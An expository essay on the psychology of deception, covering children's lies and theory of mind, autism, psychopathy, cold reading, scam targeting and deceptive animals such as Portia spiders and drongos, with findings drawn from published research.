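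Training can also make children who have understood false beliefs for years lie more. Gao and colleagues recruited 115 Chinese children aged nine and ten and gave them a disappointing present. Only 35 told a polite lie about it. The researchers gave 32 of those who had not lied four weekly lessons on stories about misunderstandings, persuasion, double bluffs and jokes, while 34 others discussed stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the children who had discussed people's thoughts were more likely to tell a polite lie, but six months later the effect had gone.

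Nine- and ten-year-olds rarely fail a simple false-belief task, so the lessons probably did not teach them a concept they lacked. The lessons may have drawn their attention to the giver's feelings or made a polite lie seem like the right response. Similarly, training may have affected what the three-year-olds were inclined to do as well as what they could understand.

Customs probably also affect whether children deceive. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* reports that, among Hai||om children in Namibia, those competing with another child were not significantly more likely to deceive that child than those cooperating. Older children deceived no more than younger ones. Most of the experiments described here took place in China, Europe or North America, so children elsewhere may start lying at different ages.

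### Learned tricks or early mindreading?

Researchers have argued over what early lies mean since about 1990. Michael Chandler, Anna Fritz and Suzanne Hala watched 50 children between two and a half and five play a hide-and-seek board game, and reported in *Small-scale deceit* (1989) that even the youngest used a range of deceptive strategies. They concluded that these children already had a working theory of mind and knew that others could hold false beliefs. They thought the standard false-belief task underestimated young children.

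Beate Sodian's experiments suggested the opposite. Three-year-olds usually failed to mislead a competitor by pointing to an empty container, while four-year-olds had little trouble. The younger children understood that they were in a contest, because they could physically stop the competitor from getting the prize, but they had difficulty deceiving him. Heinrich and Liszkowski's review of later research supports these results. With proper controls, most children struggle to lie in such tasks before about age four.

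It is harder to say why three-year-olds struggle to point deceptively. Pointing to the wrong place means resisting a strong habit of pointing to where things are, whereas stopping a competitor by force doesn't require children to suppress a truthful answer. In experiments by Stephanie Carlson and colleagues in 1998 and by Hala and James Russell in 2001, three-year-olds who had trouble pointing deceptively could still place a marker that would send a competitor to the wrong location. Someone who sides with Chandler can say these children knew how to create a false belief but lacked the self-control to do it by pointing, while someone who sides with Sodian can say they had learned only that people go where the marker is. So neither success with markers nor failure with pointing shows whether a child is thinking about belief.

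Heinrich and Liszkowski tried to avoid both the direct question and the long practice by using a puppet show to test 82 German children aged about three and a half. A puppet called Maxi hid a sticker in one of two boxes and left. For some children, a frog then came to look for the sticker in order to help. For 50 others, a bear came to steal it. The child could tell the newcomer where the sticker was, indicate the wrong box, say nothing or physically get in the way. The newcomer approached slowly and did not ask anything at first, so the child could act without a prompt.

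Nearly all the children helped the frog, and about half gave the bear false information. They misled the bear more often than the frog from the first trial and did not mislead him more often in later trials, so they had not learned to do this from rewards during the game. They had seen Maxi fool the bear once, which may have given them the idea of tricking him, but Maxi had done it by pretending to put a sticker in a box, not by pointing to the wrong box. Children who passed a standard false-belief task were more likely to mislead the bear, as were those who could say beforehand that they would lie, though far fewer children could say this than misled him.

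This is some of the best evidence that three-year-olds can use an understanding of belief to deceive in a new situation. It is less decisive about what such deception requires, because a child who points to the other box may be trying to send the bear there rather than to make him think the sticker is in it. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues make the same distinction about toddlers, whose first deceptions may be meant to change what people do and not necessarily what they believe.

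An experiment could test this by letting the child see that the bear had watched Maxi hide the sticker. A child following a rule about pointing bears towards empty boxes would still point to the empty one, while a child keeping track of what the bear knew would have reason to grab the sticker instead of pointing.

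## What do autism and psychopathy show about the skills behind deception?

As children grow up, their language, memory and self-control improve along with their understanding of belief, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them better liars. Psychologists can also compare people of similar age or ability who differ in theory of mind. If deception depends on theory of mind, people who struggle to work out what others think should deceive less often or less well. If people deceive a lot because they are good at working out what others think, a group that deceives a lot should do well on tests of theory of mind.

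Researchers have studied autistic people for the first comparison and people with psychopathic traits for the second. Autism is a lifelong condition that affects how people communicate and interact, and many, but not all, autistic people find theory-of-mind tests difficult. Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that includes impulsiveness, low empathy and a readiness to exploit others. The two are quite distinct. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* describes a Portuguese study of about 200 men, half of them prisoners, that found no correlation between autistic and psychopathic traits in either group.

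### Stopping an opponent and misleading one

In 1992 Beate Sodian and Uta Frith tested whether autistic children and adolescents could keep a reward from an opponent, in one task by physically stopping the opponent and in another by lying or pointing to the wrong place. *Deceptive behaviour in autism*, a 2021 review of 28 studies by Bagnall, Russell and colleagues, reports that the autistic children did well at the first task but generally did worse than the comparison children at the second. The autistic children evidently understood the contest and wanted to win it, so a lack of motive does not explain the result.

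Verbal ability doesn't seem to explain autistic participants' difficulty with deception either. Most of those with the language ability of a four- or five-year-old failed a deception task that most non-autistic four-year-olds passed. When Sodian and Frith controlled for false-belief understanding, neither autism nor verbal ability predicted who could deceive. This fits the idea that success depended on understanding false beliefs. But only five of the autistic participants had more advanced language, and three of them passed.

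In *Out of sight or out of mind* (1992), Simon Baron-Cohen used a game that needs hardly any words. The player hides a penny in one hand, and an opponent guesses which. The autistic participants enjoyed keeping the penny out of sight, but did not seem to understand that the opponent wasn't supposed to know where it was. In experiments of this kind, autistic players more often left the empty hand open or let the opponent watch the penny change hands. People with an intellectual disability and the same or a lower mental age did not have this difficulty. Performance in the game also correlated highly with scores on a false-belief test.

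A player can hide a penny by following a rule to close a hand round it. To see why the empty hand should be closed too, the player has to consider what the opponent would conclude from seeing it open. But autistic and non-autistic children don't always perform differently. In 1997 Claire Hughes and colleagues found that the two groups did equally well at the game.

### Pointing away from what you can see

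Other experiments suggest that autistic people's difficulty with deception may have little to do with modelling the opponent's mind. In the windows task, a child can see through a window which of two boxes holds an object, and has to point an opponent, who can't see in, to the empty one. Autistic participants were more likely than four-year-olds or children with intellectual disabilities to keep pointing to the full box, trial after trial. In 1993 Hughes and James Russell removed the opponent, so there was nobody to deceive, and the autistic participants did no better.

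Hughes and Russell proposed that the difficulty was mainly one of executive function. This could explain Sodian and Frith's result, as well as why the three-year-olds could stop a competitor but struggled to point him the wrong way. However, a simpler, automated version of the task supported neither explanation. When Russell and colleagues tried it in 2003, autistic children did as well as children with intellectual disabilities, with or without an opponent.

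Nurit Yirmiya and colleagues (1996) tested whether people who deceived an opponent understood what they had done. Participants hid an object, and could then lay false footprints, or erase all the footprints and lie about where the object was. Six of 14 autistic adolescents and adults deceived the opponent, but only two of the six could say where the opponent would look. Of 16 non-autistic children, 15 deceived the opponent, and 12 of those 15 correctly said where the opponent would look. Yirmiya and colleagues thought this counted against poor self-control as the explanation for the autistic participants' wrong answers, because the false footprints were a visible clue to the right answer.

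The four who deceived the opponent but could not predict the search may have been following a rule about footprints. If so, they deceived without understanding the target's false belief, as some young children seem to. They may also have understood the game better than the question. In a similar experiment in 2000, 10 of 12 autistic participants deceived the opponent and 7 of those 10 predicted the search. These results did not differ significantly from those of the non-autistic children. With groups this small, two or three people can change the result.

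### What a low score means

These comparisons assume that autistic people have a weaker theory of mind, which researchers dispute. Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Frith first tested the idea directly in 1985, with the story of Sally and Anne. Hodder Education's *A theory of mind* notes that later results contradicted it, since second-order tests were passed by many adults with Asperger's syndrome (a diagnosis then given to autistic people whose language had developed on time). *The Brunswik Lens Model* also notes that not all autistic adults have difficulty with theory of mind or executive function. People with a weak theory of mind, whatever their diagnosis, matter most to the question, and a group average can therefore hide them.

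A low score may also have a cause outside the person taking the test. Peterson and Siegal's *Insights into Theory of Mind from Deafness and Autism* summarises 11 studies of deaf children. Those from hearing families generally did no better on false-belief tests than autistic people of similar mental age. One explanation is that these deaf children have had fewer chances to talk with their families about what people think. Some researchers go further and argue that autistic people have a different style of communication rather than a deficit, and that misunderstandings arise between their style and that of non-autistic people. *Read my lips, not my body*, which takes this view, asked eight autistic adults about their social values and found truth and honesty to be one of five themes. If this view is right, tests that pit autistic people against non-autistic opponents may underestimate the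 autistic participants' abilities.

### Autistic people who lie, and how they feel about it

Autistic children lie of their own accord. In one experiment with the peeking test, 14 of 15 autistic children lied about looking, and in a second, eight of 16 did. They found it harder to keep the lie up. When an adult asked what the object was, only one of the 14 in the first experiment pretended not to know, though five of the eight in the second did. Most of the autistic children in the first experiment also told a polite lie about a disappointing present, as convincingly as other children did.

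Bagnall and colleagues take this as evidence that autistic children are willing to lie but less able to, which is a reasonable reading for lies that have to survive further questions. In the first experiment, second-order understanding was associated with keeping up the lie among the non-autistic children but not among the autistic ones. However, only one of 14 autistic children succeeded, so there was almost no chance of detecting what success depended on. Memory may matter too. In a 2019 experiment by Wei Ma and colleagues, autistic children with better working memory deceived an opponent more often (a correlation of 0.62). The correlation with false-belief understanding was lower (0.46), and false-belief understanding did not predict whether the children lied about peeking.

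Autistic adults have had more time than children to learn how to deceive. In 2021 Bob van Tiel and colleagues had autistic adults, aged about 34 on average and of above-average intelligence, play a deception game against a computer. They did as well as other adults, and lied more than them when lying was optional but earned more points. However, a computer has no beliefs, so a player could win by learning how it responded.

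In *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations*, Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2023) asked 41 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults how far they agreed with statements such as "I lie to stay out of arguments with people". The groups did not differ significantly in their inclination to lie. The participants also took a test of theory of mind, in which they watched animated triangles and judged whether the triangles were interacting physically, mentally or not at all. In the autistic group, scores on this test were unrelated to the inclination to lie (a correlation of 0.02). In the non-autistic group, people with higher scores were less inclined to lie (−0.53), perhaps because they were more aware of the harm a lie could do. In both groups, people who found lying more acceptable were more inclined to lie.

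This is good evidence that theory of mind does not by itself make people want to lie. It is weaker evidence about whether people need theory of mind to lie well, because the questionnaire did not measure whether anyone believed the lies, and the two groups' theory-of-mind scores did not differ significantly. Also, most of the autistic participants were women, although more men than women are diagnosed with autism.

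*Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 56 autistic and 58 non-autistic students. The two groups reported similar numbers of lies in the past 24 hours, 1.8 and 2.2 on average. In 12 imaginary situations, the autistic students were about as likely as the others to lie for themselves or for another person, but less likely to lie for a group they belonged to, such as a sports team. They also expected to feel guiltier, to find lying harder and to be believed less often. Blackhurst and colleagues suggest that some autistic adults spend less time in groups, and so have less experience of situations in which people lie for one another.

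One autistic writer reported, "I become extremely anxious when I have to tell a little white lie", and another found lying "very painful". In a 2012 analysis of autistic adults' narratives, Pier Jaarsma and colleagues found moral objections to lying as well as physical and psychological discomfort, though some of the writers had learned that other people do not always welcome honesty. Other autistic writers have described hiding their diagnosis to protect themselves from stigma. Someone who avoids lying because it feels wrong or distressing may still be able to lie, so researchers who count only lies would mistake that person's reluctance for inability.

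### Do people with psychopathic traits read minds better?

Psychologists usually assess psychopathy in prisons with the Psychopathy Checklist, on which an interviewer rates a person for traits such as callousness, impulsiveness, manipulative behaviour and pathological lying. Because the last two count towards the score, it is unsurprising that people with high scores manipulate others. It remains an open question whether they understand other people's minds unusually well.

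In 1996 James Blair and colleagues asked 25 psychopathic and 25 other offenders to explain what characters in stories were thinking, feeling and intending, and found no difference between the groups. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010) reports that boys with psychopathic tendencies all scored 14 out of 14 on first- and second-order theory-of-mind tasks. But boys without such tendencies averaged 13.9, so the test was too easy to show whether the first group was any better. The autistic boys averaged 13.2, which is lower but too high to suggest that they had no theory of mind. The boys with psychopathic tendencies differed from the others in caring less about victims.

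Song, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance*, combined 42 studies of 7,463 people. Those with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory-of-mind tests. The correlation was −0.126, so psychopathic traits account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores. An experiment would need nearly 400 participants to detect such a small effect reliably, so Blair's result with 50 is compatible with it. In samples drawn only from prisons, other forensic settings and psychiatric institutions, the correlation was −0.107 and could have been due to chance.

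The psychopathic traits most relevant to deception do not appear to come with better theory of mind. Song and colleagues found that interpersonal and emotional traits, which include manipulativeness and callousness, went with slightly worse scores than impulsive and antisocial traits did. Some of the tests are questionable, such as one that asks people to match words to photographs of eyes, which may measure how well they recognise emotions. But the correlation was much the same (−0.112) for tests that met a stricter definition of theory of mind. In a more recent result, however, adults who reported more callousness and less empathy did better at interpreting social situations, according to *Researchers studied psychopathy and mind reading ability. One result was particularly surprising* (Dolan, 2025). This deserves a follow-up, but a single result does not outweigh the evidence from 42 studies.

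### Able to take a perspective, but less affected by it

Most of these tests ask people directly what someone else thinks. Lindsey Drayton, Laurie Santos and Arielle Baskin-Sommers (2018) tested whether prisoners also take in another's perspective when nobody asks them to. The prisoners saw a human avatar in a room with dots on the walls, and had to say how many dots either they or the avatar could see. Hot Air's *How psychopaths see the world* (2018) explains that people are slower to count the avatar's dots when there are other dots behind it, because their own view interferes. They are also slower to count their own dots when the avatar sees a different number, even though its view is irrelevant to that task.

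Psychopathic prisoners showed as much of the first kind of interference as other prisoners, but much less of the second. They could take the avatar's perspective when the task required it, but it affected them less when the task did not. Neuroscience News' *Psychopaths’ Disregard for Others is Not Automatic* (2018) adds that the size of this difference correlated with the number of assault charges against a prisoner.

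*Thinking about Others' Minds* connects this to manipulation, suggesting that people with psychopathic traits may consider another's perspective when it helps them get something and otherwise ignore it, which would spare them from noticing the distress they cause. The idea is plausible, but counting dots is very different from cheating someone. Cecilia Heyes's doubts about what apes' gaze shows also apply here, since an avatar facing a wall may draw attention to that wall just as an arrow would. The weaker interference might then reflect how psychopathic prisoners direct their attention, not how they understand other minds.

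The evidence for a difference in concern is better. *Dissecting empathy* distinguishes sharing another person's feelings from understanding what that person thinks or feels. Among 110 adults from the general population, those with more psychopathic traits shared others' feelings less but were no worse at taking their perspective. Those with more autistic traits had more difficulty taking others' perspective, but did not share their feelings any less.

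Weak restraint is harder to assess, because self-control can support either honesty or cheating. *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior* (Muñoz García, Gil-Gómez de Liaño and Pascual-Ezama, 2023) describes research by Sebastian Speer and colleagues which found that control helps people inclined to be honest to cheat, and people inclined to cheat to be honest. An impulsive person may therefore tell more spontaneous lies but be worse at keeping to a story.

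People who deceive often need not be skilful at it. Suppose two people each have 20 chances a month to gain by lying. One lies 16 times and is believed half the time, and so deceives someone eight times. The other lies only four times but is believed nine times out of ten, and so deceives someone three or four times. The first person deceives more than twice as often, despite being much less skilful, because they are more willing to lie, and a theory-of-mind test does not measure that willingness.

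### Capacity, motive and practice

How often people lie therefore depends on at least three things: whether they can work out what will mislead the target, whether they want to mislead, and how much practice they have had. The autistic children who could stop an opponent but not mislead one had a motive to deceive. Many autistic adults can lie but prefer not to. The psychopathic offenders in Blair's experiment understood other people's thoughts about as well as other offenders did, so a better understanding is unlikely to be why such people manipulate others so much.

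Training studies show that capacity is hard to separate from practice. In a 2005 experiment by Naomi Fisher and Francesca Happé, autistic children and adolescents trained in theory of mind and executive function did better at a deception game than those who had no training, much as theory-of-mind training led honest three-year-olds to lie. Because the 2005 training also covered executive function, the improvement is not evidence for theory of mind alone.

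Autistic children can also learn to deceive through practice, without any lesson about minds. Ryan Bergstrom and colleagues (2016) taught three autistic children to tell polite lies about unwanted presents by giving them a rule, acting out the situation and giving them feedback. Within a few sessions, all three could lie in a sincere tone with a suitable expression, including to adults who had taken no part in the training. However, the situation was the same each time, so the children may have learned when to say they liked a present without learning why saying so pleases the giver.

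## How do cold readers, scripted fraudsters and some animals manage with feedback?

A fortune-teller has to impress a stranger within minutes, yet many clients come away convinced that the fortune-teller knew all about them. People who deceive strangers can make up for some of what they don't know about a particular target by saying things that are true of almost everyone, dealing only with those who respond, or watching how the target reacts and adjusting.

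### The same sketch for everyone

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) describes a trick he played on the 39 students in his introductory psychology class. They filled in a questionnaire about things like their hobbies, reading and ambitions, and a week later each received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch consisted of the same 13 statements, most of them from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

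Forer asked the students to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics. Sixteen gave it 5, eighteen gave it 4, four gave it 3 and one gave it 2, an average of about 4.3. On average, they accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements as true. The student who gave the sketch a 2 had accepted only five statements, but still rated the questionnaire 4 out of 5 as a test of personality. When Forer read out the first statement and asked who had something similar, every hand went up and the class burst out laughing.

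All but one of the students agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. Most of the sketch was therefore true, at least in their own opinion. They were wrong to believe that the questionnaire had revealed it. Forer intended this mistake, so he was thinking about their beliefs, but he didn't need to know anything about any individual student.

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect, and later experiments have replicated it. *The Barnum Effect*, a set of university lecture slides, gives an average rating of 4.2 for replications in the 1970s and 1980s.

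A sketch based on real knowledge of the person may be no more convincing than a general one. *Cold Reading* (Hyman, 1977) reports a 1955 experiment by Sundberg in which two experienced psychologists wrote a sketch of each of 44 students from the student's results on a standardised personality test. Each student then chose between this sketch and a general one, and 26 of the 44 chose the general one. Chance could easily produce a majority that small, so the general sketches may not have been more convincing, but the psychologists' knowledge gave their sketches no visible advantage. The psychologists were trying to be accurate, however, and someone who used the same test results to flatter each student might have done better.

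The way a performer presents a sketch also affects how highly people rate it. In experiments by C. R. Snyder, people typically gave a general sketch 3 to 4 out of 5 when they thought it applied to everyone, and about 4.5 when they thought it was written for them personally. Hyman and his students gave one sketch to two groups at Harvard, telling one group it came from an astrologer and the other it came from a new personality test. Both groups found the individual statements equally true, but the personality-test group rated the sketch as a whole more highly. A performer can therefore gain a good deal from a convincing setting, and can use the same setting for every client.

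### Letting the targets select themselves

Most people will agree that they are self-critical, but a fraudster has to find the very few who will send money to a stranger. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) explains how an implausible story can help. Sending an email about a secret fortune in West Africa costs almost nothing, but answering the replies takes a lot of work, which is wasted if the person becomes suspicious and drops out. A story that most people find ridiculous puts them off before the fraudster has done that work.

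Suppose a fraudster can send the same large number of people either a plausible story or an obviously false one. Each person who pays nets him $2,000, and each person who replies but never pays wastes $20 worth of his effort.

| Story | Replies | People who pay | Gain | Wasted effort | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 1,000 | 8 | $16,000 | $19,840 | −$3,840 |
| Obvious | 50 | 5 | $10,000 | $900 | $9,100 |

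The obvious story misses three people who would have paid, but it also keeps away 947 who would not. If G is the gain from someone who pays and C the cost of someone who doesn't, answering everyone who replies is profitable only when the share who will pay is greater than

C / (G + C)

The formula for when a bird should attack striped insects gives 20 / 2,020 here, or about 1 per cent. Only 0.8 per cent of those who answer the plausible story will pay, compared with 10 per cent of those who answer the obvious one.

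The fraudster can't see who is gullible but doesn't need to, because gullible people identify themselves by replying. But the obvious story earns more only if replies cost enough to answer. If answering were free, the plausible story would earn $16,000 and the obvious one $10,000.

Herley's evidence that fraudsters work this way is indirect. On a website that collects such emails, 51 per cent named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34 per cent named another West African country, although many people associate Nigeria with fraud. Herley does not compare the profits of real campaigns. Fraudsters may just copy emails that have worked for others, without knowing why they work. The filter would then explain why the emails persist even if no sender had thought of it, much as a free-floating rationale explains the plover's display.

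Selection only finds the likely payers, and someone still has to persuade them. In a romance or investment fraud, several people could share this work. Suppose one person writes the opening messages and a chart of common replies with an answer to each. A second person handles the correspondence by looking up each reply on the chart, and needs only to recognise which kind of reply has come in. The first person had to anticipate what people would ask, and a third, more experienced person has to take over when someone's questions aren't on the chart.

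### Fishing for a reaction

In cold reading, a performer convinces a stranger that they know all about the stranger's personality and problems. Hyman explains that cold readers assume most clients come about love, money or health. They get further clues from the client's age, clothes and way of speaking. Then they try out general statements and pursue whichever ones make the client react. They also "fish" by turning a statement into a question, and later present the client's answer as a discovery.

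Suppose a man of about forty visits a palm reader. At first she knows only what she can see and what usually brings people to her. She says time is short and asks whether to begin with the line for love, for work and money, or for health. He chooses work and money, so she now knows roughly what is worrying him. She studies his hand and says someone close to him seems to be involved. He nods, so she knows she is right, but not who it is. She asks whether this person is older than him. When he looks puzzled, she says she means someone who behaves like the older one, and he laughs and says that is exactly his brother. Now she knows who it is, and that he is probably younger. She mentions a disappointment between them and waits. He tells her he lent his brother money to open a café and has had none of it back. Ten minutes later, she traces a line across his palm and says he has been generous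 to a relative who has not repaid him.

The palm reader's client may well tell his wife that the reader saw the loan in his hand. Hyman once watched a tea-leaf reading in which the client talked for three quarters of the time. Afterwards she insisted that she had not said a word, and praised the reader for telling her things she had told the reader herself.

Feedback like this can narrow down the possibilities quickly. If a client might have any of 32 problems, all equally likely, and each statement fits half of those that remain, five clear reactions will identify the right one. By then the cold reader has learned much about what is on the client's mind. Feedback allowed the palm reader to start without a model of this particular man, but it also helped her build one.

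A performer can also exploit what people say without building a model of them. Hyman describes Doctor, a computer program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what a person typed and turned the person's statements into questions. If it found nothing usable, it printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on". Hyman calls it "a primitive cold reader" and reports that many people refused to believe they were dealing with a program.

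The sociologist Harold Garfinkel ran an experiment that used no feedback. People described a serious personal problem and then asked a "counsellor" in the next room yes-or-no questions. His answers came from a table of random numbers, but the typical participant was sure that the counsellor understood the problem and was giving sound advice. Hyman argues that people always use their own memories and expectations to make sense of what others say. This usually helps them understand, but it also lets them find advice in a random "no".

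### Spiders and drongos

*Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders, preys on other spiders. It often walks onto another spider's web and moves the silk, making vibrations that mislead the resident. Jackson and Wilcox (1993), in *Spider flexibly chooses aggressive mimicry signals for different prey*, present evidence that *Portia* finds the right signal partly by trial and error. It makes many different signals, then settles on those that get a response, which it may see or feel through the web. Researchers found this in three species, and *Reliance on trial and error signal derivation by Portia africana* adds a fourth.

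A predatory firefly that inherits a single delay for answering males' flashes can catch only males that respond to that delay. *Portia* can deceive many kinds of spider, including some for which it has no ready-made signal. Its rule is to keep changing the signal until the resident spider moves in a useful way, then repeat the signal that worked.

Fork-tailed drongos are African birds that follow meerkats, pied babblers and other animals around. They give alarm calls when they see a predator, and the other animals benefit by running for cover. But when one of these animals finds something large to eat, a drongo may give a false alarm and take the food the animal leaves behind. In the Kalahari Desert, drongos get 23 per cent of their food by weight from theft, according to Flower, Gribble and Ridley (2014), in *Deception by Flexible Alarm Mimicry in an African Bird*.

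An animal that keeps hearing false alarms should learn to ignore them. Flower and colleagues played three alarm calls, 20 minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. When all three calls were the same, the babblers went back to eating sooner after the third. When the third call was of a different kind, they stayed away from the food about as long as before. Each drongo has between 9 and 32 kinds of alarm call to choose from, many of them copied from other species.

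To see whether drongos exploit this, Flower and colleagues observed 151 occasions when a drongo tried again to rob the same target. The drongos changed their call about three quarters of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, and those that did so were then more likely to get the food. Both differences were only just statistically significant, so the study needs repeating. But the babbler experiment makes them more plausible, because it shows that changing the call affects the target.

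Drongos also tend to use the target's own alarm call. Babblers stayed away from food longer when a drongo mimicked another species' alarm than when it gave its own, but they stayed away equally long whether it mimicked a babbler or a starling. Flower and colleagues suggest that copying the target may be a rule of thumb that works well enough across many species.

Biologists have often seen such flexible use of honest and false signals as a sign of something like theory of mind. Flower and colleagues are more cautious, since different mechanisms can produce similar behaviour. A drongo could follow the rule "if that alarm failed, try another" without knowing that the babbler has stopped believing it. Birch likewise counts the false alarms as deceptive but allows that the drongo may not intend to create a false belief. A useful test would be to let a drongo watch a babbler ignore another drongo's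 alarm. A drongo that keeps track of what the babbler has stopped responding to would have reason to avoid that call, while one that learns only from its own failures would not.

Changing the signal works only if the target's response depends on the signal. Cunha and Griesser (*Who do you trust?*, 2021) studied Siberian jays, whose neighbours sometimes give false warnings to get at their food. Breeding jays fled sooner and stayed away longer after warnings from former members of their own group than after warnings from neighbours or strangers. A neighbour whose false warning failed might do no better with a different one, because the jays' response depends on who is calling.

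### What the performer has to represent

These cases may not seem to count against the view that deception and manipulation require a model of the target's mind. Whoever wrote the astrology book probably knew a lot about what people like to hear, and a palm reader who notices a client nodding at the right moment seems to be reading the client's mind.

A script can contain its author's knowledge of people in general, but the performer need not share it. Hyman began reading palms as a teenager to earn money. At first he only pretended to believe in palmistry, but after a few years he had convinced himself. Then a friend suggested that he tell some clients the opposite of what their lines meant according to palmistry, and these readings were just as successful. While he was a believer, he had been giving clients a false idea of palmistry without knowing why they accepted it. Because he was sincere,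 he was no longer deceiving them on the traditional definition, but they were as mistaken as when he was pretending.

The script's author also doesn't have to understand why each line works. A performer who drops the lines that don't interest clients and keeps the ones they like will end up with a good script, much as natural selection improves an animal's display.

Whether reading reactions counts as mindreading depends on what the reader infers from them. A palm reader can stay on a subject just by noticing that the client nods, but she needs some idea of his feelings to suggest that he feels let down by his brother. She may also wait ten minutes before bringing up a loan he has mentioned, because she expects him to forget telling her and to believe that she found out for herself. That would be second-order attribution, but she could also have learned from earlier clients that readings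 go better when she waits.

*Portia* and the drongo need even less than the palm reader, since they only have to register whether the target moved as they wanted. Someone tuning a radio by ear adjusts to results in the same way, and a radio has no mind to model. Counting any use of feedback as a model would make the claim that deception requires one almost trivial, as would counting the information stored in a plover's display.

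Skilled cold readers probably build models of their clients, and Hyman thinks they generally do better than readers who recite a memorised sketch. Cold reading is therefore good evidence that a model helps. The evidence that deception can succeed without a model comes from cruder performances, such as Forer's identical sketches, Doctor's stock phrases and Garfinkel's random answers.

### When a failure is costly

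Feedback is most useful to a deceiver who can afford to fail. Suppose a deceiver has five stories, only one of which will work on a particular target, and has no idea which. If failures cost nothing, the deceiver can try each in turn and is certain to succeed. If the target walks away after half of all failures, the chance of success falls to

1/5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16) ≈ 39 per cent

If the first failure ends the attempt, the chance of success is only 20 per cent. Now suppose the deceiver knows enough about the target to rule out three of the stories. The chance rises from 20 to 50 per cent when there is only one try, and from 39 to 75 per cent when the target sometimes walks away after a failure. It stays at 100 per cent when the deceiver can try every story. Knowledge of the target therefore improves the odds considerably, but only when a failure may end the attempt.

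*Portia* faces this problem because the spiders it hunts can kill it. It copes partly by not provoking dangerous prey. According to *Extended spider cognition*, jumping spiders that invade webs use signals that make small residents attack as if an insect were caught in the web. They use different signals to draw larger, more dangerous residents to the edge of the web without setting off a full attack. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* describes how *Portia fimbriata* approaches one larger species only when that spider is busy wrapping up an insect. In both cases the hunter can rely on something it observes, such as the resident's size or behaviour.

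*Portia* can also plan a route before it sets out. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which spiders on top of a tower could see two walkways, one leading to dead spiders that served as lures and the other to pieces of leaf. A spider had to climb down to reach either walkway, and by then the researchers had removed the lures and the leaves. Of 266 spiders, 251 chose the walkway that had led to the lures. None had been in the apparatus before, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error.

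In Dennett's terms, an animal that learns from the results of its own actions is a Skinnerian creature, and one that works out a solution before acting is a Popperian creature. Cross and colleagues argue that *Portia* is Popperian. The experiment is strong evidence that these spiders represent where prey is and how to get there. But the lures were dead, so it is not evidence that *Portia* also represents what its prey perceives or expects.

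Fraudsters can make each failure matter less by approaching many people. If one target stops replying, they can try another version of the story on the next, so they learn about people in general even if they get only one chance with each. The attempts still cost money. Herley considers a fraudster who has $10,000, spends $20 on each attempt and will succeed with one target in a thousand. There is about a 60 per cent chance that the money will run out before anybody pays.

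Someone who has to deceive one person at the first attempt can't spread the risk like this, and may have to work out beforehand what that person is thinking. Hyman retells a story from the magician John Mulholland about a character reader who did so in the 1930s. A woman of about thirty came in wearing a wedding ring, expensive jewellery, a cheap black dress and shoes for people with foot trouble. The reader concluded that her husband had recently died and left her without money, and that she now had a job that kept her on her feet. He guessed that another man had proposed, and that she wanted to accept but felt guilty about marrying so soon. He told her it was all right to marry without delay.

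People seldom retell the readings in which such guesses were wrong, so the story doesn't show how often they are right. But from a list of what different clothes mean, the cold reader could have inferred only that the woman was a poor widow with a tiring job. To guess that she also felt guilty, he needed some idea of how a woman in her position might feel about a proposal.

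## Does deceiving a wary target demand tracking what it knows?

People who consult a character reader usually hope to be impressed, and few try to catch the reader out. Other targets look for signs of deception. A manager who suspects an employee of skipping work may already know where he was, and a reed warbler may throw an egg out of its nest because it looks slightly wrong. If deception ever requires modelling the target's mind, it should with targets like these.

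### Checking the speaker and checking the story

Epistemic vigilance is the set of checks people apply to what they are told and to the person telling them. Sperber, Clément and colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that without it, people could not safely rely on one another's word as much as they do, because speakers often gain by misleading their listeners.

Some of the checks are about whether the source knows the facts and is willing to share them. Both can vary with the topic and the occasion. Someone who is normally reliable about Japanese prints may be less so when she has one to sell.

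Listeners also check the content of what they are told. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. You know that doctors train for many years, so you have to doubt either Lucy or your belief about Gil. Sperber and his co-authors think these checks take little effort, because a listener has to recall some related beliefs just to understand a remark, and any contradiction with those beliefs then shows up. But the checks cover only the beliefs the listener recalls, so a listener may miss a lie that something else they know would expose.

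Children show simple forms of vigilance as early as 16 months, when they notice that someone has used a familiar word wrongly. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children’s vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds preferred to believe a kind informant over a nasty one. Children did not understand that what a known liar said was false until they were four. A target can therefore be wary of the right people without understanding what a lie is.

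### Hard to fool, or trusting by default?

Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, has since argued that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. Timothy Levine's truth-default theory seems to imply the opposite. As Top, Verbrugge and de Weerd (2026) summarise it in *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, people assume that others are telling the truth, and often don't consider that they might be lying until something arouses suspicion.

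Levine's side can point out that even trained people are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even when the liars are three years old. Outside the laboratory, most lies come to light later, through a confession or new evidence. Trusting by default also makes sense if lies are rare. Oesch (2016), in *Deception as a Derived Function of Language*, reports a survey of more than 1,000 Americans, who told fewer than two lies a day on average. Five per cent of them told half the lies. Someone who believes everybody will therefore usually be right, and will be badly wrong mainly about a few people.

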